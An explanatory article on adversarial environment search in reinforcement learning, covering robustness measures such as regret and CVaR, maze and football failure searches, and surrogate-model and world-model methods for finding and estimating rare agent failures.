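# Adversarial environment search in reinforcement learning: how training environments affect the robustness of agents

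## What are environment settings, and when is an agent robust to them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated road, or a warehouse. Developers usually train an agent on many versions of its environment and score it by its average result across them. Adversarial environment search means searching for the versions in which the agent does badly. Developers use it to test finished agents and to choose which versions to train an agent on.

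At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each possible action given what the agent has observed. In modern systems, a neural network computes it. An *episode* is one run from a starting position to an end, such as reaching a goal or running out of time. The *return* is a weighted sum of the rewards in an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds only 0.37 to the return. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

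### Levels and level distributions

Suppose an agent in a maze on a ten-by-ten grid earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal. The designer can put a wall in any square and can move the goal. These adjustable features are the *environment settings*. For a simulated robot, they might include friction or the weight of a limb. A *level* is the environment with a value chosen for every setting, in this case one particular maze. Even this small maze allows 2¹⁰⁰ wall layouts, or about 10³⁰, before counting goal positions, so nobody can test an agent on all of them.

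*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses θ for a level, Θ for the set of all levels, and Λ for a *level distribution*, which assigns each level a probability. V(π;θ) is the average return of policy π on level θ, taken over randomness in the agent's actions and the environment's responses. The standard technique, *domain randomization*, trains the agent on levels drawn at random from a fixed Λ.

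Other authors use different terms for the same things. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, call them an environment's "free parameters" and let them vary from step to step, as when a simulator pushes a robot with changing forces. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "context" and require it to stay fixed for the whole episode, as a level does. The walls of the maze, for example, stay in place until the next episode, while the agent's position changes as it walks.

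How a designer specifies levels affects how anyone can search them. In Procgen, a suite of games that Kirk and colleagues use as their running example, a single number called a seed determines the whole level. Levels are easy to generate this way but hard to study, because nobody can use the seed to move one wall without changing anything else. When the settings are explicit, an adversary can change one at a time and see how each change affects the agent.

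### Four measures of performance

The usual score is the average return,

V(π;Λ) = E[V(π;θ)], with θ drawn from Λ.

Domain randomization aims to raise this average. But a level with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a weight of only one ten-thousandth in the average, so total failure there barely lowers it. *An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search* (2019) argues for looking beyond the average because it can be close to its maximum even when performance drops sharply in some regions of the settings.

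An alternative is the worst-case return, the minimum of V(π;θ) over all θ in Θ. It does not depend on Λ, so a rare failure counts as much as a common one. But if Θ includes a maze whose goal is completely walled off, every policy gets a return of 0 there. The worst-case return is then 0 for every policy, so it cannot be used to distinguish good agents from useless ones.

Regret repairs this by comparing the agent with the best anyone could have done on the same level:

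G(π;θ) = max V(π′;θ) − V(π;θ), where the maximum runs over all policies π′.

In the sealed maze, the best achievable return and the agent's return are both 0, so its regret is 0. The measure of interest is the largest regret, the maximum of G(π;θ) over Θ. Regret also corrects for levels where returns are low only because the route is long. Suppose again that γ = 0.99, and that an agent takes the shortest possible route of 100 steps in a big maze, for a return of 0.37, but wanders for 40 steps in a small maze where 10 would do, for a return of 0.67. The agent's worst-case return is in the big maze, although it played that maze perfectly. Its largest regret is in the small maze, where the best achievable return is 0.90 and its regret is therefore 0.90 − 0.67 = 0.23, compared with 0 in the big maze.

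Computing regret requires knowing the best achievable return. In a small maze, a shortest-path calculation gives this value. Most tasks have no such method, and Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, call regret intractable to compute in all but the simplest ones, so practical methods estimate it. The comparison policy π′ may also suit one level perfectly and walk straight to the goal, while an agent that sees only the corridor in front of it has to explore. Some regret is then unavoidable, even for the best possible agent.

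*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure borrowed from finance, lies between the average and the worst case: it is the average over the worst share α of levels. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact form. Let q(u) be the smallest value z for which the chance of a result no better than z is at least u. Then

CVaR at level α = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0 to α.

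At α = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst result that Λ can produce. Rigter and colleagues also give an equivalent form, in which CVaR is the lowest average an adversary can bring about by reweighting the outcomes, if it may multiply the probability of any one outcome by at most 1/α.

CVaR depends on which outcomes it is calculated over. Rigter and colleagues apply the formula to the return of a single episode, which includes luck. Robustness to environment settings instead calls for V(π;θ), which averages out the luck within a level. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time on every level has a CVaR over levels of 50% for every α, but its CVaR over single episodes is 0% for any α up to one half.

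### An example with 10,000 mazes

Suppose Λ gives equal probability to 10,000 solvable mazes. The undiscounted return is 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 if not, so the average return equals the success rate. The agent always solves 9,990 mazes and never solves the other 10.

| Measure | Result | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 99.9% | 9,990 of 10,000 |
| Worst-case return | 0% | any of the 10 failures |
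| Largest regret | 100% | 1 was achievable, the agent got 0 |
| CVaR at the 1% level | 90% | the worst 100 mazes include 90 that the agent solves |
| CVaR at the 0.1% level | 0% | the worst 10 mazes are the 10 failures |

The budget form of CVaR gives the same answers. At the 1% level, the adversary can raise each maze's probability from 1 in 10,000 to as much as 1 in 100. It raises the ten mazes the agent fails to this limit, so they make up 10% of episodes and the success rate is 90%. At the 0.1% level, the limit is 1 in 10, so those ten mazes make up every episode and the success rate is 0%.

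A tester who does not know about the ten mazes is unlikely to find them by testing at random. The agent solves a random maze with probability 0.999, so it solves all of 100 random mazes with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A test of 1,000 mazes still misses every failure about 37% of the time, and it takes around 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In general, random testing needs at least 1/ε episodes to establish with confidence that a failure rate is below ε, according to *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018). The numbers in the example are invented, but *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (Ruderman, Everett and colleagues) reports the same pattern in agents with human-level average scores that fail on strikingly simple mazes.

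Whether failing ten mazes in 10,000 matters depends on where the agent is used next. If it moves to a building whose layout resembles those ten, and half of its episodes there take place on one of them, the same agent's average drops from 99.9% to about 50%. The average and CVaR change with Λ, while the worst-case return and the largest regret depend only on which levels are in Θ.

An agent is robust only over a particular set of levels and by a particular measure. The strictest sensible definition requires its largest regret over Θ to be small, which means the agent comes close to success wherever success is possible. When the largest regret is impossible to compute, or a very rare failure is tolerable, a high CVaR at a small α is the practical substitute. A high average is not enough under either definition.

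### Failures inside and outside the training distribution

Some failures happen on levels that the training distribution could have produced. The standard Procgen protocol, as Kirk and colleagues describe it, trains an agent on 200 levels drawn at random and then tests it on the full distribution, so even a test level that is new to the agent could have been drawn for training. Other failures happen on levels that had zero probability under the training distribution. An agent that trained only with its goal in the northern half of the maze would never have met a goal in the south, however long it trained. Robots that learn in simulation and then work in the physical world also face conditions outside their training distribution, because no simulator reproduces real friction and real motors exactly.

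Failures inside and outside the training distribution call for different remedies. Enough random draws from the training distribution will eventually find a failure inside it, and more training, or training that favours hard levels, might remove it. Researchers can find a failure outside the distribution only by widening Θ beyond what training covered, and to remove it they must widen the training levels or hope that the agent generalises.

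In practice, the border between levels inside and outside the training distribution is less sharp than the definition suggests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the example of a mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Mazes with the cheese elsewhere are technically inside the training distribution, but if they come up once in 10,000 episodes, they have little influence on what the mouse learns. A deployment where the cheese can be anywhere will then seem to its designers like a different environment. A useful description of a failure therefore gives the level's probability under the training distribution, not just whether it is zero.

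### Changing the environment or changing what the agent sees

In machine learning, "adversarial" usually refers instead to adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered very slightly to change a neural network's output. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a three-toed sloth that a network labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. When noise too faint to see is added, the network labels it a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) gives the formal version, in which the attacker starts from an input x and looks for the x′ that changes the output most while the distance between x and x′ stays below a small bound.

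The same attack works on reinforcement learning agents, through their observations. Attacks on observations are among the most familiar kinds, but Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list five targets: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and the policy itself. Schott and colleagues distinguish attacks on observations from attacks on the environment's dynamics, the rules that determine what effects actions have. A false observation doesn't change the true state of the world, so it affects the rest of the episode only if it leads the agent to act differently. A change in the dynamics alters what happens next even if the agent acts as before. The attackers in their survey typically interfere step by step during the episode. An adversary that chooses levels acts only once, before the episode starts, and the agent then observes the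 maze accurately.

The changes in an adversarial example have to be small because the attacker needs to know the right answer for the altered image, and the only easy way to guarantee this is to keep the image looking the same to a person. If the attacker repaints half the picture, it may no longer show a sloth, in which case the network's new label isn't an error. A simulator removes this constraint because, however far the adversary moves the walls, the program can check whether the agent reached the goal, and a path search can check whether the goal was reachable. The adversary can therefore search all of Θ rather than only the neighbourhood of some starting level.

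The simulator checks a success criterion that somebody wrote, and that criterion can be wrong in unusual levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward signal is reliable in such levels, but acknowledge that in practice reward functions may be faulty there. The risk is slight for a criterion like "reached the goal square" but considerable for one like "drove well".

An adversary in this sense also doesn't have to represent an enemy. Kohli and colleagues stress that agents need protection from failures that arise naturally as well as from attacks. For example, a building can contain an awkward corridor without anyone having sabotaged it.

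### Testing a fixed agent and choosing training levels

Once the agent is trained, π stays constant and the adversary looks for a θ on which the agent fails. In Uesato and colleagues' version, the adversary picks a starting condition, runs the agent, records whether it failed, and uses the results so far to pick the next condition, until it finds a failure. Engineers can then debug the agent or reject it. A related task is to estimate how often the agent would fail under Λ. A search that favours hard levels has to correct for that bias, or it will overestimate the failure rate. An unsuccessful search is, by itself, little evidence that the agent is robust. Kohli and colleagues warn that a weak adversary gives a false sense of security, and report image classifiers that looked robust against weak attacks but scored close to zero against stronger ones.

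The same kind of search can supply training levels while the agent is still learning. Dennis and colleagues named this *unsupervised environment design* (UED). Training starts with a random policy. An algorithm generates levels to suit the current policy, the policy trains on them, and the cycle repeats. The level distribution is therefore a function of π, and domain randomization is the special case in which that function is constant. If the algorithm chooses levels by regret, training aims at the policy π that minimises the maximum of G(π;θ) over Θ. A tester with a fixed agent faces only the inner problem of finding the maximum over levels.

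A good test level can still be a poor training level. If an agent never reaches the goal of a solvable maze, the maze clearly exposes a fault in the agent. But the agent also never earns the reward, so it gets no information about which of its actions were better than others.

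## Can an agent with a high average score fail on simple levels?

An agent with a high average score can fail on simple levels. In 2018, Ruderman and colleagues at DeepMind studied agents that navigate 3D mazes and score as well as human players on average. They searched over maze layouts and found some surprisingly simple ones in which these agents failed to find the goal at all.

### The maze task

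The agent sees the maze from a first-person view, and a program generates the layouts. *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (2018), a separate study from the same year, describes a comparable task in which the agent can move forwards or backwards and turn left or right. It earns 10 points for reaching the goal and 1 point for each apple it collects, with a penalty of 0.2 points to keep it off the walls. Each time it reaches the goal, it starts again in the same maze, and it has 1,200 steps to reach the goal as many times as it can.

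Researchers also use scores of this kind to compare agents with people. *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016) tested earlier agents in 3D mazes with up to 10,800 steps per episode. Its best agents reached human level in two mazes where the goal stayed in one place, and got 91% and 59% of the human score in two similar mazes where the goal moved. In this literature, "human-level" means a total score close to a person's, so a human-level agent could still fail particular mazes every time.

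### Searching for mazes that defeat the agent

Neural networks usually learn by following gradients, but a maze has no gradient to follow because each wall is either there or not. DeepMind's researchers therefore used derivative-free optimisation to minimise the agent's expected reward, according to Kohli and colleagues. This kind of search chooses the next maze using only the rewards from the mazes tried so far. Averaging the reward over several runs helps, because a maze that the agent solves seven times in ten then scores lower than one it always solves, and the search can use that difference to find mazes with even lower scores.

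When the team drew mazes at random, they almost never saw one with a high failure probability, but the search found mazes where that probability was close to 1. Bad luck cannot explain failures in nearly every run, so something about these layouts must cause the agent to fail.

The researchers then removed many of the walls, and the agent still failed most of the time. Removing a wall can shorten the best route to the goal or leave it unchanged, but can never lengthen it, so a long or winding route cannot explain the failures. The simplified maze may still be harder for this particular agent, which might lose a landmark or end up in a kind of open space it rarely met in training. Programmers shrink a faulty input in much the same way when they debug software, since whatever remains probably has something to do with the fault.

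### Failures that transfer between agents

Ruderman and colleagues also ran other agents in the mazes they had found. The failures carried over, even to agents whose neural networks had a significantly different structure.

Suppose a second agent fails on 1% of random mazes. If its weaknesses were unrelated to the first agent's, it would also fail on about 1% of the mazes that a search had found to make the first agent fail. A much higher failure rate means that the two agents share a weakness. That shared weakness can't come from the random seed used to train one agent, or from a quirk of one network design. The mazes are simple, so they are unlikely to be hard for every agent. The most plausible remaining causes are things the agents have in common, such as their training levels or learning method.

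Transfer doesn't show which of these is responsible. To find out, researchers would have to change one and hold the other fixed, for example by retraining the same network on a wider range of mazes. Transfer between a few agents also doesn't mean that every agent would fail in the same mazes, particularly one trained on different levels.

Attacks on observations provide a parallel. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) examines the directions in which a small change to the image in Atari games most affects an agent's choice of action. Agents with ordinary training and agents trained to resist such attacks shared these directions. So a different training procedure doesn't necessarily remove a common weakness, although sensitivity to small changes in an image may have little to do with getting lost in a maze.

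When failures transfer between agents, a developer can test the next agent with little compute by reusing mazes that an earlier search found. But a second agent with a different architecture is a poor backup if it fails on the same mazes as the first.

### Searching a learned space of worlds

A search over individual walls or pixels has a huge number of options, most of which produce nonsense. Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019), in *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reduced the options by learning a compact description of levels first. They took a set of worlds from a handcrafted generator and trained a variational autoencoder on them. This is a pair of neural networks, one of which compresses each world into a short list of numbers, z, while the other rebuilds a world G(z) from the list. An optimiser then looks for

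z* = argmax M(G(z), T(z)),

where T(z) is what the agents do in that world and M is whatever the tester wants to maximise, such as the crash rate or the negative of the reward. One of their two optimisers, CMA-ES, samples a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and moves the distribution towards the best of them. The other, Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model to the scores so far and tries the points that look most promising.

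In the racing game, a single agent drives laps as fast as it can, and the episode ends if it leaves the track. The search found a track with many sharp, unexpected corners where the agent consistently crashed and earned a reward of 0.13. The same agent earned 0.99 on the best track the search found, a simple, nearly rectangular one.

In the other game, four agents compete to harvest resources, which grow back faster when other resources are nearby. The agents' average reward was 0.61, but the search found one world where it fell to 0.05 and another where it rose to 0.92. In the low-reward world, the resources are too scattered to speed up each other's regrowth. Even perfect players would earn less there, so reward alone can't show how much of the drop comes from poor play and how much from the world itself. The racing result is better evidence of a fault in the agent, because a more careful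 driver could probably have taken the corners.

A retraining experiment supports that reading. Everett and colleagues trained new drivers only on tracks where agents crashed more than half the time. The crash rate fell from 0.11 to 0.04, but reward also fell by 5% because the new drivers went more slowly.

They also used the method to choose harmless levels. In a version of the harvest game, one agent has a beam that temporarily removes its rivals. New agents trained only on levels where nobody had removed anyone, typically because walls kept the armed agent away from the rest. The average number of steps per episode in which agents were out of play dropped from 0.51 to 0.05, and a measure of equality between the agents' rewards rose from 0.33 to 0.78, though the group earned less in total. The armed agent had never learned that using its beam increases its reward, so it might well start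 using it if it kept learning among its rivals.

### Football positions that defeat a strong team

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem of unfair levels by searching for high regret instead of low reward. Its method, MADRID, targeted TiZero, which was then the strongest team of agents at Google Research Football, a simulated 11-a-side game. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing system. Each level sets the starting positions of the 20 outfield players and the ball, using 42 coordinates. Play stops at the first goal or after 128 steps, compared with 3,000 steps in a full match.

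Nobody knows the best possible play from such a position, so the researchers compared TiZero with 51 reference teams. Of these, 48 were versions of TiZero that its developers had saved during training, and three were simple bots that come with the game. The reference team plays the position against TiZero, then TiZero plays the same side against a copy of itself:

estimated regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero).

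V is the first team's average result over four runs, where a run counts as 1 if that team scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if neither team scores. When a weaker team gets a better result from the same position against the same opponent, the position wasn't hopeless. The best possible team would do at least as well as the reference, so apart from chance, the estimated regret is a lower bound on the true regret.

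To avoid finding the same weakness repeatedly, the search also divides the pitch into 160 areas by the position of the ball and keeps one level for each pairing of an area with a reference team, 8,160 in all. At each iteration it takes a stored level, moves the players and the ball by small random amounts, and estimates the new level's regret. The new level replaces the one stored for its area and reference team if its regret is higher, so a level with the ball in front of the goal never replaces one with the ball in midfield.

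On random positions the average regret was slightly below zero, as expected for a team stronger than all its reference teams. On around 90% of the positions the search produced, the weaker team did better than TiZero. The reference teams scored against it about 70% of the time. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried drawing every new level from scratch while still storing the worst for each area. This matched the original search early on but then fell behind, so much of the later progress came from altering positions that already caused TiZero trouble.

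The researchers watched the worst cases and saw TiZero often pass to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shoot into its own goal for no apparent reason. Its players always sprint, and three defenders failed to stop a single opponent who moved slowly with the ball. TiZero also shot from narrow angles and kept the ball when a teammate was better placed to score, though even the easiest built-in bot passes in that situation.

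The regret figures are probably somewhat too high. The game involves chance, and a search that keeps the highest of many noisy estimates will keep some that are high by luck. For example, if either team would score from a certain position half the time and never concede, there is a 1 in 256 chance that the reference scores in all four of its runs and TiZero in none. With 8,160 places to fill, the search will keep some flukes like this. Luck cannot account for faults that the researchers could see and explain on video, such as the offside passes.

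MADRID can also miss failures that the maze search would catch. A position that defeats TiZero and all 51 references has an estimated regret near zero, so the search does not select for it. Ruderman and colleagues' mazes defeated several agents at once, so comparing those agents with one another would not have revealed the failures.

### Are the levels too unlikely to matter?

Anyone who searches 10³⁰ mazes for one where the agent fails should expect to find it. If random sampling almost never produces such a maze, the failure barely lowers the agent's average score. A maze that comes up once in a billion episodes can be ignored if the agent will only ever meet levels from its training distribution and no single failure does much harm.

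Researchers in the field share some of this concern. At the 2019 workshop where Ruderman presented the maze results, a panel on research priorities recommended more work on adversarial examples with realistic threat models (Krakovna, 2019, *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*).

But the relevant figure is the combined probability of all the mazes that trigger the same fault, not the probability of one exact maze. If all 2¹⁰⁰ layouts of a ten-by-ten maze are equally likely, each has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, including those the agent solves. Wall removal suggests that many variants of a failing maze also fail. If 20 of its walls made no difference in any combination, about a million variants would fail. That is still a negligible share of 10³⁰, and DeepMind's random samples indicate that failing mazes are rare as a group under the distribution the team sampled from.

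The simplicity of the mazes also matters because a generator can make simple layouts rare. *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* generated its 1,100 maps with recursive depth-first search, which carves corridors through a solid block until it has visited every cell. In its standard form, this method never produces open rooms or loops, though real buildings often have both. An agent can therefore see almost no examples of a layout in training and still encounter it early on elsewhere.

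Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, describe changes to the state of the environment as natural for embodied agents, such as robots, and note that few studies of adversarial attacks consider them. Korkmaz studied attacks on observations in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* and found that changes that disrupt an agent are abundant and can be found by more natural means than a worst-case search. This evidence concerns images, so it supports the case for levels only by analogy.

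The objection has the most force against the football results. The search can put 20 players anywhere on the pitch, including in arrangements that may never arise in a match that starts from kick-off. But TiZero sprints constantly in every position, and any opponent can exploit this by slowing down. Opponents can also steer a game towards positions that suit them, so a position's frequency in training is a poor guide to how often it will arise against them. Samvelyan and colleagues cite an adversary that beat KataGo, the leading Go program, in more than 97% of games, although human amateurs beat that adversary easily. Failure wasn't rare in the racing game, where drivers with ordinary training crashed in 11% of episodes.

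A tester can also answer the objection by confining the adversary to levels from the training distribution. Uesato and colleagues did this, using a learned predictor of failures to guide the search. They tested five simulated humanoids whose task was to stay standing, and the median one fell about once in 110,000 episodes. About nine falls in a million episodes would hardly matter in a video game but could be serious for a heavy robot that works near people.

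## How are rare failures found, and how is their rate measured?

The simulated humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes will pass almost any ordinary test. Even a test of 300,000 random episodes has a 6.5% chance of finding no fall, because (1 − 1/110,000)^300,000 ≈ 0.065. Uesato and colleagues trained their humanoids for fewer than 300,000 episodes, so a random test that reliably finds one failure can take more episodes than training did.

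The amount of testing needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate. A tester needs about 3/ε passes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below ε, just as it took about 3,000 random mazes to expose a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company for which a single accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles to be reasonably confident that the car was worth releasing.

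Measuring the failure rate takes many more tests than finding one failure. When the rate is estimated by random testing, its relative error scales as 1/√(nε), where n is the number of episodes and ε is the failure rate, according to *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026). Since nε is the expected number of failures, an error of about 10% requires about 100 failures. For the humanoid, that takes 11 million episodes.

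### Learning where an agent is likely to fail

Uesato and colleagues reduced the number of runs needed to find a failure by screening levels before running the agent on them. In their driving task, a level is a race track described by 12 numbers, and the agent fails if it hits a wall. In the humanoid task, a level is a starting pose, and the agent fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. The outcome also depends on chance, so each level x has a failure probability f*(x). A tester who knew f* could find a failure fastest by running the riskiest level repeatedly. Nobody knows f*, so the researchers trained a neural network, f, to predict it.

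The researchers trained the network on the log of the agent's own training, so they didn't need to run new episodes. They used this log because earlier, weaker versions of the agent had failed far more often, whereas 300,000 episodes of the finished agent would contain only about three falls. For each episode, they gave the network the level, the outcome, how far training had progressed, and how much random exploration the agent was using. They left out the early part of training, when the agent failed very frequently, and kept the last 150,000 driving episodes and the last 200,000 humanoid episodes. To predict the finished agent's failures, they set the progress input to the end of training.

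A simplified case shows why failures by earlier versions of the agent can help. Suppose the probability of failure is g(x)·h, where g(x) is the difficulty of level x and h is the agent's general weakness. An early version that fails 100 times as often as the final one supplies 100 times as many examples from which to learn g. The network may still get h badly wrong for the final agent, but this doesn't affect the search, because the same h multiplies every level's score and leaves the ranking unchanged.

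The search then repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch of random levels from the level distribution, 1,000 for driving or 10,000 for the humanoid.
2. Compute f for each level, and pick the one with the highest predicted risk.
3. Run the agent on that level. Stop if it fails, and otherwise start again with a new batch.

Drawing a new batch each time keeps the search from getting stuck on one level that f wrongly rates as dangerous. Across five driving agents, the search needed a median of 5 episodes to find a failure, compared with 1,000 for random testing. Across five humanoids, it needed 33, compared with 110,000. With ten times as many candidates per batch, the search's medians fell to 3 for the driving agents and 11 for the humanoids.

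The saving in time was smaller because the predictor also has to be trained. Finding a humanoid failure took 77 hours with random sampling. With the predictor, it took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes of training, which is about 61 times faster overall. The saving in episodes matters more when each episode needs a physical machine and a person to supervise it.

Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the levels on which the agent had failed during training. For the humanoids, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, fewer than random testing but far more than the predictor. Replay found no failures for one of the five humanoids because it had learned to handle all the levels it had previously failed, although it still failed on others.

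### Estimating the rate from a biased sample

*Importance sampling* corrects the bias of a search that favours dangerous levels. Let p(x) be the probability of level x under the level distribution, and let q(x) be the probability with which the tester draws it. Each failure then counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure:

estimated rate = (1/n) Σ c(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where c is 1 if the agent failed in that test and 0 if it passed. If the tester draws a level 50 times as often as it would normally occur, each failure on it counts for one fiftieth. The two factors cancel, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true rate on average. The one condition is that q must give some probability to every level on which the agent can fail.

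Suppose 1% of levels are hard and the agent fails on them 10% of the time, while it never fails on the other 99%. The true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1%. The tester runs 1,000 episodes and draws half of them from the hard levels. Each hard-level failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. About 50 of the 500 hard episodes end in failure, so the estimate is about 50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.1%, which matches the true rate.

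Random testing gives the same estimate on average, but 1,000 random episodes are expected to contain only one failure, so the estimate's typical error is 0.1 percentage points, as large as the failure rate itself. Importance sampling reduces the typical error to about 0.014 points, which random testing would need more than 50,000 episodes to match.

In practice, levels range from easy to hard, so the tester has to decide how strongly to favour the risky ones. Uesato and colleagues prove that the most precise estimate comes from making q(x) proportional to p(x)·√f*(x). A level where the agent fails 40% of the time should therefore come up twice as often, relative to its natural frequency, as one where it fails 10% of the time. To do this, they draw a random level, run the agent on it with probability √f(x), and otherwise discard it, which takes almost no computation. An inaccurate f makes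 the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, provided f is never zero on a level where the agent can fail.

The researchers compared the methods by counting how many episodes each needed for its estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. They measured the true rates by running 5 million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid.

| Task | Random testing | With the failure predictor | Saving |
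|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, to find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid, to find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Driving, to estimate the rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid, to estimate the rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

(The savings for finding one failure are medians across agents, so they differ slightly from the ratio of the two columns.)

The predictor saves less work in estimating the failure rate than in finding a failure. A search can stop after exploiting a single weakness, but an estimate needs a sample that covers every kind of failure in roughly the right proportion.

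Better estimates also help developers choose which version of an agent to release. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent saved at regular points in training. After 500,000 random episodes spread across them, 36 versions had never failed, so random testing could not rank them. The predictor-based method picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing picked. Taking the last version would have been a poor strategy, because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

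### Surrogate models and evolutionary search

Later researchers call a failure predictor a *surrogate model*, because it stands in for running the agent, which takes a lot of computation. Uesato and colleagues used theirs only to pick, from a random batch, the level it predicted was most likely to make the agent fail. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) uses one to build such levels step by step.

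Indago trains a classifier on the levels and outcomes in the training log, then searches for levels with a high predicted risk of failure in one of two ways. Hill climbing starts with one level, makes several small changes, keeps the version with the highest predicted risk, and repeats. A genetic algorithm works on a population of levels, combining parts of promising ones and altering the results. In the best versions of both, the search starts from levels on which the agent failed during training. It also calculates which setting most affects the predicted risk, and changes that one. In a parking task, for example, turning the car to face away from its space might make a solvable level too hard for the agent.

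Biagiola and Tonella tested agents on parking a car, walking as a humanoid, and driving along a road. Each method produced 100 levels, and the table shows how many of them the agent failed on average.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Riskiest of a random batch, as in Uesato and colleagues | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago with hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
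| Indago with a genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The genetic algorithm found the most failures, but many were alike. In driving, Biagiola and Tonella grouped the failures by the path the car took and measured how evenly they were spread across the groups, where 0% means all the failures were in one group and 100% means they were spread evenly. The genetic algorithm scored 13% and hill climbing scored 87%. They recommend hill climbing because 11 different crashes are more useful to an engineer than 42 similar ones.

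When training resumed on the failed levels, every agent learned to solve them, so none of the failures came from an impossible task.

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used evolutionary search on whole episodes instead of levels. Their tool, STARLA, treats an episode as a sequence of states and actions and uses a genetic algorithm to search for sequences that end in an unsafe state. A learned model predicts which sequences contain a fault. To make prediction easier, STARLA treats two states as the same if the agent assigns nearly the same value to every available action in both. On two small standard problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill, STARLA found significantly more faults than random testing with the same number of episodes.

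STARLA searches for violations of safety requirements rather than low reward. A car that doesn't stop at stop signs can arrive sooner and earn more reward, so a search for low reward would miss that failure. STARLA only handles agents that choose from a fixed list of actions, so it can't test one that sets a continuous steering angle.

*The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) introduced Indago-Nexus, a version of Indago that looks for levels that have a high predicted risk and differ from those it has already chosen. In parking, it found a median of 10 failures, against 14.5 for Indago with a genetic algorithm, but they covered 7 distinct types instead of 5. In driving, the number of types rose from 3 to 5.5. On the humanoid, both tools typically found only one type.

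### Predicting the whole episode

The strongest results from 2025 and 2026 come from Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*. Indago's classifier goes straight from a level to a prediction of pass or fail, and makes no use of what happened during the training episodes. DreamTest learns from every step of them. It trains a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how an episode will unfold, including what the agent will observe and do next. Given a new level, the model generates several imagined episodes without running either the simulator or the agent. At each step t, it predicts the probability that the episode ends there and the probability that such an ending would be a failure. The risk score of an imagined episode is

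Σ P(the episode ends at step t) · P(failure if it ends at step t),

and the level's score is the average over the imagined episodes. A search algorithm uses these scores to choose 50 levels, and only then does the real agent run.

Xu and colleagues tested DreamTest on the same three tasks as Indago and combined ten independently trained models of each kind to make the predictions more stable. With its best search algorithm for each task, DreamTest found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 on the humanoid, and 12.2 in driving. The best competing combinations of a surrogate and a search algorithm found 11.2, 17.6, and 6.8. The differences were statistically significant in parking and driving, but not on the humanoid. Random testing found fewer than one failure in parking and in driving, and at most four on the humanoid.

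The imagined episodes help most when the outcome depends on a long interaction between the agent and the level. Xu and colleagues removed the episodes, kept the same trained network, and measured how well it ranked failing levels above passing ones. In driving, the score fell from 0.39 to 0.18, where random ranking would score about 0.12. For the humanoid, the score barely changed, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the robot stays up.

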